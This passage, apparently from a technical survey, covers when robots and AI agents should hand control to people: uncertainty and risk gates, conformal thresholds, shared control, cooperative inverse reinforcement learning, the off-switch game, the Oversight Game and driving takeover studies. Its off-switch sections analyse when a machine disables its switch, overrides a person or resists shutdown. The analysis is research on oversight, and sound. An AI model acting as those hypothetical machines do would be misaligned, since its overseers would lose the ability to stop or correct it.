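where $\pi_k(s)_j$ is component $j$ of the action that network $k$ proposes, and $D$ is here the number of components. If five networks would lower the gripper by 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 mm, the variance is 0.4. If they would lower it by 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 mm, the average is still 5 mm, but the variance is 13.6.

EnsembleDAgger also checks the robot's action against the expert's. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the rule, the robot may act only if the spread is below one limit and the robot's average action differs from the expert's by less than another. The expert has to supply an action at every step, so the rule makes training safer but does little to reduce the attention the expert must give.

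The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong action. In the earlier example of the post, networks trained on squared error all learn to steer straight ahead, between the operators' two routes, so the novelty reading stays low while the arm drives into the post. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also reports that uncertainty estimates do not match the moments when people step in, and it trains its gate to imitate people's decisions about when to intervene.

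### Estimated chance of failure

Some states are familiar and still dangerous, such as the moment when the ring meets the peg. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates whether the robot will finish the task. It trains a value function towards

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task is complete,} \\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi_R(s')) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{Risk}(s) = 1 - Q(s, \pi_R(s)).$$

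$Q$ is the chance of success, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ for each remaining step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that is certain to seat a gear has a risk of 0.10 if it needs 10 more steps and 0.39 if it needs 50. The risk reading is therefore higher at the start of a long task, even if nothing is wrong.

ThriftyDAgger calls the person if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. The table shows results for one simulated arm learning the ring task. The takeovers and human steps are averages over successful training episodes.

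| Gate | Takeovers | Human steps | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| Person decides (HG-DAgger) | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 1.0 | 8 | 49% | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 0.8 | 35 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger (both) | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

Using both signals clearly helped. But ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many human steps as HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from more data rather than better timing. On a real robot routing a cable, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

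### From a budget of human time to a threshold

A factory manager would find a risk reading of 0.5 hard to interpret, so ThriftyDAgger lets users set a budget for help requests instead. With a budget of 1%, it sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the readings that 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

This budget limits how often the robot requests a takeover, but not how long each takeover lasts. In successful training episodes, the person still made 42% of the movements. Takeovers were long because control returned to the robot only when the risk was below its median and the robot's action was close to the person's.

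A budget for the operator's working time has to account for the length of each takeover. Suppose an operator can spare six minutes per hour for an arm that takes one step per second, and a takeover lasts 30 seconds, including the time to get ready. The operator can then handle 12 takeovers per hour. The arm works alone for the other 54 minutes, or 3,240 steps, so it can request a takeover once every 270 steps. The budget is therefore about 0.4% of steps, or 0.2% each for novelty and risk. Setting it to 10%, the operator's share of the hour, would produce a request about every ten steps and take up 75% of the operator's time.

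High readings tend to come in clusters, so replaying old runs and counting the takeovers a threshold would have started is more accurate than counting the states above it. The budget should shrink as the robot improves, because some readings will always be in the top 0.4%, even if the policy no longer fails.

### AGSA: learning from judgements about the handover

Xue and colleagues' method, AGSA, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains the gate on people's opinions of its decisions. The gate estimates the long-term value of calling the person and of leaving the robot in control, and picks the higher. When it calls:

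1. The person says whether the state really needed a takeover. The judgement $I(s)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. The person controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, four in the experiments.
3. The person says whether this stretch went better than their previous one. A reward model $r_\psi$ learns from these comparisons with the same pairwise formula as T-REX.
4. The gate receives the reward $I(s) + \lambda \sum r_\psi$, where the sum covers the person's steps and $\lambda = 0.03$.

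The robot learns from the same penalty for takeovers as in RLIF, except that here the gate decides when takeovers happen. The robot itself never trains on the person's movements.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, AGSA's average scores were 94, 118 and 87, where 100 is the score of a good reference policy. RLIF scored 92, 83 and 16, and EnsembleDAgger scored about 20 on each. Students new to a driving simulator also supervised a car in it while the researchers added random delays to the controls. AGSA needed the person for 40% of the steps, whereas RLIF needed someone to watch all the time. Afterwards, the car trained with AGSA completed 40% of new drives on its own, compared with 19% for RLIF. The students rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.7 with RLIF.

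AGSA assumes that people judge more reliably than they act. The simulated tests could not check this, because the software computed the comparisons from the true reward and the timing judgements from an expert's value function. Leaving out the comparisons did more harm than leaving out the timing judgements, but Xue and colleagues did not test AGSA with wrong feedback. The driving test used people's opinions. Its results suggest that these were good enough to be useful, but nobody measured how often they were right.

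People's judgments are likely to contain errors. Crowd workers made many mistakes when they compared videos for T-REX. AGSA's comparisons may be harder, since two successive takeovers usually start in different situations, and a clumsy rescue from an easy position can look better than a skilful one from a hard position. Random errors in judging the timing have a limited effect. If a person misjudges 20% of requests, a necessary request earns 0.8 on average and a needless one 0.2, so the gate still learns which is better. But if the person approves every request out of politeness, both earn 1 and the gate can't learn the difference from that feedback.

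The gate also receives no direct judgement when it makes no request, so people can flag false alarms but not missed dangers. A rejected request scores 0, the same as no request, so the judgement alone does not train the gate to make fewer requests.

Xue and colleagues prove that the team does worse than the better of the person and the robot by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's largest error. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100, so an error of 0.005 in a single state is enough for the bound to guarantee nothing.

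### Asking before the attempt starts

For short tasks, it can be simpler to decide at the start who will do the whole attempt. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, give each demonstration a cost $c_d$ and each failure a cost $c_f$, which stand for the human time they take. The robot makes the attempt itself if

$$\big(1 - \hat p(s) - \alpha\hat\sigma(s)\big)\,c_f < c_d.$$

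Here $\hat p$ is the robot's estimated chance of success from starting state $s$, based on its recent results in similar states. $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the robot more likely to try when the uncertainty is large. With $c_d = 1$, $c_f = 5$ and $\alpha = 0$, the robot asks for a demonstration whenever its estimated chance of success is below 80%, as under Chow's rule. With $\alpha = 1$, a robot with $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.25$ has an optimistic cost of 0.75, which is below $c_d$, so it makes the attempt. If more results reduce $\hat\sigma$ to 0.1 and leave $\hat p$ unchanged, the cost rises to 1.5 and the robot asks for a demonstration. The demonstrations also train the robot, so it needs fewer of them over time.

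In 1,200 simulated attempts at pushing a block, the method's total cost was 758 to 820, depending on $\alpha$. Collecting 200 to 400 demonstrations first and then leaving the robot alone resulted in a total cost of 934 to 1,029. On a real robot driving through a partly closed door, the method's total cost was 442 over 400 attempts, compared with 517 when the same number of demonstrations was given at the start. Neither comparison includes a person doing every attempt. Rigter and colleagues assume that the person always succeeds, so the total cost of that option would be 1,200 in the block test and 400 in the door test. The method had therefore not yet saved any human time at the door, although it had produced a trained robot that could save time later.

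### Requests with a stated error rate

None of these thresholds comes with a promise about how often the gate will be wrong. A statistical technique called conformal prediction can provide one. Run the robot until it has $n$ successful attempts, note the highest warning reading in each, and sort these from lowest to highest. The threshold is number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

in the list. A new successful attempt under the same conditions then sets off a false alarm with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For a 10% rate and 99 attempts, the threshold is the 90th reading. Limiting missed failures in the same way requires a collection of failed attempts.

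The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 20 successful attempts, the threshold is the second-highest reading, and the true false-alarm rate can plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%. Calibration must also be repeated whenever the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) left three methods out of its real-robot tests because calibrating them on 20 attempts per round was too unstable.

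The same technique can determine when a language-model agent should pause and ask, provided the model gives each possible next action a probability. For each of $n$ past cases with known answers, the designer records 1 minus the probability of the right action, then sorts these values and takes the $k$-th. If that value is 0.75, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. It acts if exactly one action is left and asks otherwise. With probabilities of 0.55 for the left shaft, 0.35 for the right shaft and 0.10 for neither, two actions remain, so the agent asks. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the left shaft remains, so it acts. The agent will act wrongly without asking in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of similar cases.

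The 10% limit applies to all cases, including those where the agent asks, so an agent that asks in half of them can be wrong in 20% of the rest. If each task takes ten decisions, and each decision has an independent 10% chance of an error made without asking, about 65% of tasks will contain at least one such error. The calibration should therefore use whole tasks rather than single decisions.

The limit also doesn't restrict needless questions, so an agent with uninformative probabilities can meet it by asking nearly every time. This is a practical concern, because the language models' confidence scores were almost useless in the medical tests by Saketos and colleagues. The limit doesn't ensure that the agent asks before taking a step that can't be undone, either.

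### Needless and late requests

Waiting for more evidence makes a gate more accurate but slower. Reward-DAgger, for example, uses the general reward model Robometer to estimate progress from camera images, and calls the person if progress drops sharply or stops rising for a while. Li and colleagues measured the gate's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. On one simulated task, the gate needed an average of 18% of the allowed time to reach 80% balanced accuracy, and 39% to reach 95%.

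Even an accurate gate triggers needless handovers if failures are rare. Suppose a robot arm fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the gate correctly classifies 96% of failures and 96% of successes. It catches 48 failures but also interrupts 38 successful attempts, so 44% of the handovers it triggers are needless.

In tests on four real tasks, Li and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger and another gate based on uncertainty often interrupted successful attempts, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. After two rounds of retraining, the robot succeeded alone in 64% of attempts with Reward-DAgger and 53% with ThriftyDAgger. With 80 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. Reward-DAgger can't react until something has visibly gone wrong, and an arm may fumble for several seconds first. That delay is acceptable if the robot drops a towel, but not if its mistake could injure someone.

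A request can also be useless because the person can't help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a gate to estimate both how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would add. In 40 simulated situations replayed with and without help, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. AGSA's judgements could be tested in the same way, by letting the robot carry on alone in some harmless cases where the person had judged a takeover necessary.

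Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors, while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
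| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The remaining 37% of the learned gate's alerts were not necessarily needless, since some people may have ignored an alert or given poor directions. The robot recovered after 11 seconds on average with the learned gate and 14 with the fixed rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the learned gate asked for help sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it asked less often and more usefully.

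## Modelling a person and a machine that respond to each other

Operators adapt to what the machine does. They may push back against an arm that steers the wrong way, exaggerate a movement to make their intention clear, or stop checking requests that always turn out fine. The planned gates and most of the triggers described so far treat the person's behaviour as fixed. Four frameworks each model part of how the person and the machine respond to each other.

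| Framework | What each side does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Both steer at the same time | How should a machine help when it is unsure where the person is heading? |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Both act for the same reward, which only the person knows | How should a person act so that the machine learns what they want? |
| Off-switch game | The machine acts, stops, or lets the person decide | When does a machine have a reason to let a person stop it? |
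| Oversight Game | The machine acts or asks while the person trusts or oversees | When can a machine act alone more often without making the person worse off? |

### Steering together

In shared control, or shared autonomy, the software blends the commands of the robot and the person at every step:

$$a = \alpha\,a_R + (1-\alpha)\,a_H.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person steers alone, and at $\alpha = 1$ the robot does. Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. For example, if the person steers left of a post and the robot steers right, the blended command can lead into the post.

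To help at all, the robot needs some idea of the person's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the goal $g$. The robot keeps a probability for each goal and updates it from the person's inputs $u$ by Bayes' rule:

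$$p(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_H(u_k \mid s_k, g).$$

Suppose an operator is moving a gear towards one of two shafts, and both are equally likely to be the target at first. The probability of a nudge to the left is 0.6 if the operator wants the left shaft and 0.3 if they want the right one. After one nudge to the left, the probability that they want the left shaft is $0.30/(0.30+0.15)$, or 67%. It rises to 80% after a second nudge to the left and 89% after a third.

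Many systems give no help until they are confident of a single goal. With a threshold of 90%, the robot in this example would still be waiting after three nudges. Javdani and colleagues instead choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

$$\min_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(s,u,a),$$

where $Q_g$ is the cost still to come if the goal is $g$. Say that moving straight ahead leaves 8 steps to either shaft, while veering left leaves 7 steps to the left shaft and 11 to the right one. After one nudge, veering left has an expected cost of 8.3, so the arm moves ahead, which helps with both goals. After two nudges the cost of veering left is 7.8, and the arm turns.

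This calculation, an approximation called hindsight optimisation, assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. That is reasonable when the person keeps supplying inputs anyway. A system that waits until it is confident of the goal can help much less. When people steered a fork towards one of three bites of food, such a system helped only 31% of the time and took 29 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold.

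### Helping towards the wrong goal

A robot can also become more confident in a mistaken guess by treating its own movements as evidence of the operator's goal. Suppose it gives the right shaft a probability of 60% and moves the arm that way. If the software attributes this movement to the operator, and assumes it is twice as likely when the right shaft is the goal as when it is not, the probability rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92% with repeated updates, although the operator has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by updating only on the person's inputs.

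The person's inputs can also be misleading, and the true goal may not be on the robot's list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose new goals as the scene changes, and caps the probability of any goal at 95%. Suppose there are two goals, and each new input is twice as likely under the less probable one. Five such inputs bring a probability of 95% below one half, but a probability of 99.9% would take ten. The robot stops helping when the person's input points away from its planned movement for every goal. Even when one goal's probability exceeds 80%, the robot's share of the command is only $\alpha = 0.1$, so the person can always overrule it.

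Twelve people compared this system with three alternatives on tabletop tasks. One alternative predicted a goal and then carried out the whole skill by itself. It often chose the wrong task, and people lost time overriding it. With Fu and colleagues' system, people succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered without assistance, but they spent less of that time working the controls. Eleven of the twelve preferred Fu and colleagues' system.

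### Performance and the sense of control

Help can reduce a person's sense of control even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After these trials, people rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The robot always knew the goal, so wrong guesses about it could not explain any loss in the sense of control.

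As $\alpha$ rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. Over 120 trials, the correlation between path length and the sense of control was 0.52. Part of this result was built in, because the robot's command always pointed straight at the object, so giving that command more weight had to shorten the path. The fall in people's ratings of control is more informative. Some trials with a high $\alpha$ still combined a nearly direct path with a better than neutral rating.

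Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle between the person's command and the robot arm's movement. If someone pushes straight ahead and an equally strong robot command points 60° to the left, blending the two equally moves the arm 30° to the left of the person's command. Larger angles went with lower ratings, so a robot could reduce its help when the angle grows.

In a second test, people set $\alpha$ themselves with a dial. The average setting was around 0.5 in 54% of trials, around 1 in 20% and 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of the trials nobody turned it during the task, so these settings are weak evidence of how much help people want.

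The difficulty of the task may matter more. In a simple grasping test by Javdani and colleagues, ten people worked faster and used the joystick less when the robot helped towards all the goals at once than with ordinary blending, but they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending. On the harder task of spearing food, people preferred the more active help. The two groups also differed, since everyone in the first had experience with robots and the second came from the general public. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants called one assistant "too aggressive" because it often forced them onto a shorter path than they wanted. The paper's own method helps strongly only near an obstacle or the predicted goal.

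### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if the robot were not helping. Someone who knows that the robot is learning from them has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a person and a robot:

$$M = \langle \mathcal S, \{\mathcal A^H, \mathcal A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma\rangle.$$

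$\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of the next state after both have acted. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameter $\theta \in \Theta$ describes what the person wants, and only the person observes it. For example, if the person wants coffee, the robot earns reward for getting the person a coffee, not for having one itself. $P_0$ is the distribution of the starting state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

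Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrations are nearly optimal, but an example from the paper shows why such demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Let $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more. The person earns most on their own turn by making two staples, for 1.02 points, but the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, for 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn 1.00 points, which is 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for 50 points, which is 4.1 more.

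In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, making two staples and then 90 more is worth $92(1-\theta)$, which equals the 51 points from the mixed plan. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. In one illustration, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations had lower regret, though an algorithm, not a person, produced the demonstrations using information about how the robot learned. An operator who deliberately lets a gear slip to show the recovery would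 be doing something similar, but a filter that favours short, smooth recordings might discard that demonstration.

People may not be able to teach this well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that they could find it easier to give ordinary, nearly optimal demonstrations, since optimal teaching requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as the task. The best solution also assumes that both sides have agreed in advance what each action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this infeasible in practice and leave the coordination problem open.

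The solution is also hard to compute for large problems, even though the game reduces to a POMDP with $|\mathcal S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, which is far easier to solve than a general game with private information. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, describe AssistanceZero as the first scalable method. It gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with over $10^{400}$ possible goals.

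### The off-switch game

A machine may have a reason to let a person stop it if its only aim is to serve that person and it does not fully know their wishes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a single decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. It can act without consulting the person, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

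Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$ on average. A person who knows the action's value and never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 12 = 6 - 10.8e.$$

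Deferring is worth more than the 1.2 from acting as long as $e$ is below about 0.44. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 0.6, half the value of acting, because the decision then contains no information about the action.

In general, the incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb E\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$. With an error-free person, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Under noisy rationality, people err mostly when little is at stake, so their mistakes cost less than the same number of errors spread evenly.

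The machine's confidence matters as much as the person's skill:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Never better |

### Objections to the off-switch game

The most serious objection, based on the last two rows, is that a machine that is wrongly certain will override a person who is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that overriding is sometimes correct, as when a self-driving car carries a toddler who could press a big red button. They also tell designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Their reply therefore depends on the machine's probabilities being well calibrated. A machine that puts the probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.60 would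 not defer to a person who errs 10% of the time, although deferring would be worth 4.9 and acting only 1.2.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it then fails to pick useful actions to propose. In their simulations, the resulting loss grew with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also concludes that too much uncertainty makes the machine inefficient.

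In the game, the machine can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the example, a perfect investigation that did not itself reduce the payoff would be worth 6, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.9.

Even without such an investigation, private information can lead a machine to resist shutdown. Garber and colleagues, whose work Overman and Bayati cite, found that this can happen even when the machine shares the person's aims. Overman and Bayati also cite a proposal by Nayebi that ranks several objectives in strict order instead of relying on uncertainty about preferences.

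*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises the mathematics of earlier work, arguing that the original analysis was not a fully developed game and that a later, more rigorous version introduced an artificial setting. The paper models the person's response as a message to the machine and finds that the person has no incentive to lie.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision and includes no penalty for using the person's time. In the example, if consulting an error-free person carried a penalty of more than 4.8, the machine should act alone. Overman and Bayati, in a paper revised in 2026, extend the problem to a long task in which asking and overseeing both carry penalties. At each step, a trained agent with a fixed policy proposes an action. A control layer around the agent then chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses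 whether to trust or oversee.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. The game therefore does not describe an operator who can take over a robot arm without being asked. It becomes the off-switch game when there is only one decision, the person always oversees, and the only possible correction is shutdown.

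Their main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one state. If the switch does not lower the agent's expected total reward, it does not lower the person's either. This requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which the two values split into

$$V_{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U_{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V_H = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U_H(\pi_{AI}).$$

Each side's value is the shared potential $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other side's policy. So when only the agent changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. A second condition, the ask-burden assumption, requires that $U_H$ does not fall when the agent stops asking.

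Suppose acting without asking the person raises the agent's value by 2, so $\Phi$ also rises by 2. If avoiding the interruption is worth 0.5 to the person, their value rises by 2.5. But if the person would have learned something worth 3 from the question, $U_H$ falls by 3 and their value falls by 1. The guarantee also fails if the agent earns points for each gear while only the factory pays for broken shafts, because acting can then benefit the agent and harm the factory. This cannot happen when both conditions hold.

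The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward:

$$R = -\lambda\,\mathbf 1[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{person oversees}].$$

The guarantee then follows almost by definition, since anything that raises one side's total reward also raises the other's. Designing the reward is the hard part, because someone has to list the unsafe actions and the formula has to reflect what the person cares about.

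Overman and Bayati also prove that, with this reward, if some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight. Neither side of that pair can reduce oversight further on its own while keeping the task safe. They give a formula for a penalty $\lambda$ meant to be large enough to make the best policies safe. However, the proof counts every violation at full weight, while the reward discounts later steps, so a danger late in a task can need a larger penalty than the formula gives.

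If the person's and the agent's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, then when the agent benefits from switching to acting, the switch can lower the person's value by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, it allows a loss of 200.

### What the Oversight Game's experiments tested

In the first experiment, the agent learned an efficient route through a grid, and the researchers then put lava across it. The simulated person could recognise danger but did not know the way, so each correction was a random safe move. The agent and the simulated person both learned by trial and error from a shared reward. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28%.

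Overman and Bayati then penalised the person ten times as much for overseeing as they penalised the agent for asking. The agent learned to ask in about 40% of steps and the person to oversee in 32%, again with no violations. The theory does not explain this success, because the paper gives $\kappa$ as 0.5 here and the permitted loss of 200 equals the penalty for four violations.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, without saying which invitation email counts or when access should end. Asking and overseeing each carry a 3-point penalty. In this scenario, choosing carefully when to ask earns about 21 points, always acting alone loses 32, and always asking loses about 18.

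Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model separately learned the roles of agent and overseer. On average over ten runs, the agent asked at 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, and the overseer intervened at almost the same rates. Before training, both did so at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so much of what they learned was not to ask or intervene at safe steps.

No people took part, and the "human" model trained on the same reward as the agent. A risky step was also always safe if the agent asked and the overseer checked, whereas real reviewers miss mistakes. When the assistant chooses the guests, acting alone has an 80% chance of a mistake that loses 40 points, for an expected loss of 32. If an overseer missed one mistake in five, asking would still be much better, with an expected loss of 12.4, but the wrong people would get access to the house 16% of the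 time.

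## Testing the handover with real people

Most of the gates and planners in the preceding sections worked with simulated people, who do not get bored, look away or lose their skills. A factory can only find out whether its operators work well with its robot arm by testing them together, in sessions long enough for attention to lapse.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a gate calls an operator when the arm has difficulty, and the arm and operator together seat 93 of 100 gears. Whether that is a good result depends on the factory's alternatives. In the invented figures below, the arm and the operator each take a minute per gear. Each failure adds five minutes of labour, and each switch adds a quarter of a minute.

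| Arrangement | Gears seated | Human minutes | Switches | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95 | 100 | 0 | 125 |
| Machine alone | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed schedule: person does every fifth gear | 83 | 20 | 40 | 115 |
| Gate | 93 | 20 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Best possible allocation | 97 | 15 | 30 | 37.5 |

The gate has a lower total cost than any other arrangement the factory could use in practice, even though the operator alone seats more gears. It seats ten more gears than the fixed schedule for the same number of human minutes, because the operator helps with the right ones. But the human minutes in the table include only time at the controls. If the operator has to watch the arm the whole time, they rise to 100 and the gate's total cost rises to 147.5, and the factory would do better without the arm.

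The success rate of the best possible allocation shows how much a better gate could gain, but it is easy to overestimate. Suppose the person and the arm each succeed 80% of the time, independently and at random. At least one of them succeeds on 96% of the gears, but no gate could do better than 80%, because nothing about a gear shows in advance who will succeed. A fairer estimate comes from having both try each kind of starting position several times. Half of the attempts are used to determine who is better at each kind, and the other half to measure how often that choice succeeds.

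The number of people matters as well as the number of attempts. If success rates vary between operators with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, and single attempts by one operator vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$, the standard error of the average over $n$ people with $m$ attempts each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nm}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_p$ is 10 percentage points and the success rate is near 80%, which makes $\sigma_a$ about 40 points. Four people making 100 attempts each give a standard error of 5.4 points, while twenty people making 20 attempts each give 3 points for the same 400 attempts. Everyone should work under every arrangement, and the order should be random because operators get better with practice.

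### What to record

| Measure | How to record it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Count the machine's own successes separately from rescues | Rescues hide a poor machine |
| Human minutes | Include watching, answering requests and resetting the scene | Counting only time at the controls makes supervision look free |
| Switches | Log each direction and who started it | A low count may mean that nobody noticed the trouble |
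| Time to regain control | Time both the first deliberate input and the return to the person's normal performance | An average hides the slowest people |
| Errors just after a handover | Count errors in a fixed period, such as ten seconds | Hard situations cause both handovers and errors |

To deal with the last problem, the tester can put the same operator in the same situation twice, once after a handover and once when they have been in control for a while. The difference between the two results is the effect of the handover.

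### Takeover experiments in driving

Driving researchers have measured many handovers of this kind. Most of their experiments concern conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car drove at 100 km/h on a motorway while the driver did a distracting memory task. After an unpredictable interval of 30 to 60 seconds, the car requested a takeover because of a collision seven seconds ahead. Afterwards, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked.

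*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found study averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Most drivers are quick and a few are very slow, so the mean is a poor guide to how much time to allow. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 10, the mean is 2.8 seconds, but one driver in ten would miss even a 5-second limit.

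Distraction usually slows people down, but how much depends on the task. The table gives mean takeover times in seconds from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, as Liang and colleagues report them.

| Traffic | Younger, no phone call | Younger, on the phone | Older, no phone call | Older, on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
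| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

A phone call added less than 0.4 seconds in every group, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster with one. Going from low to high traffic added 0.9 to 1 second. A phone call leaves the eyes free, so we can learn little from these figures about reading or watching a film. For the factory, they suggest that a cluttered workbench could delay an operator more than a conversation does.

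### Why a fast response can be a poor one

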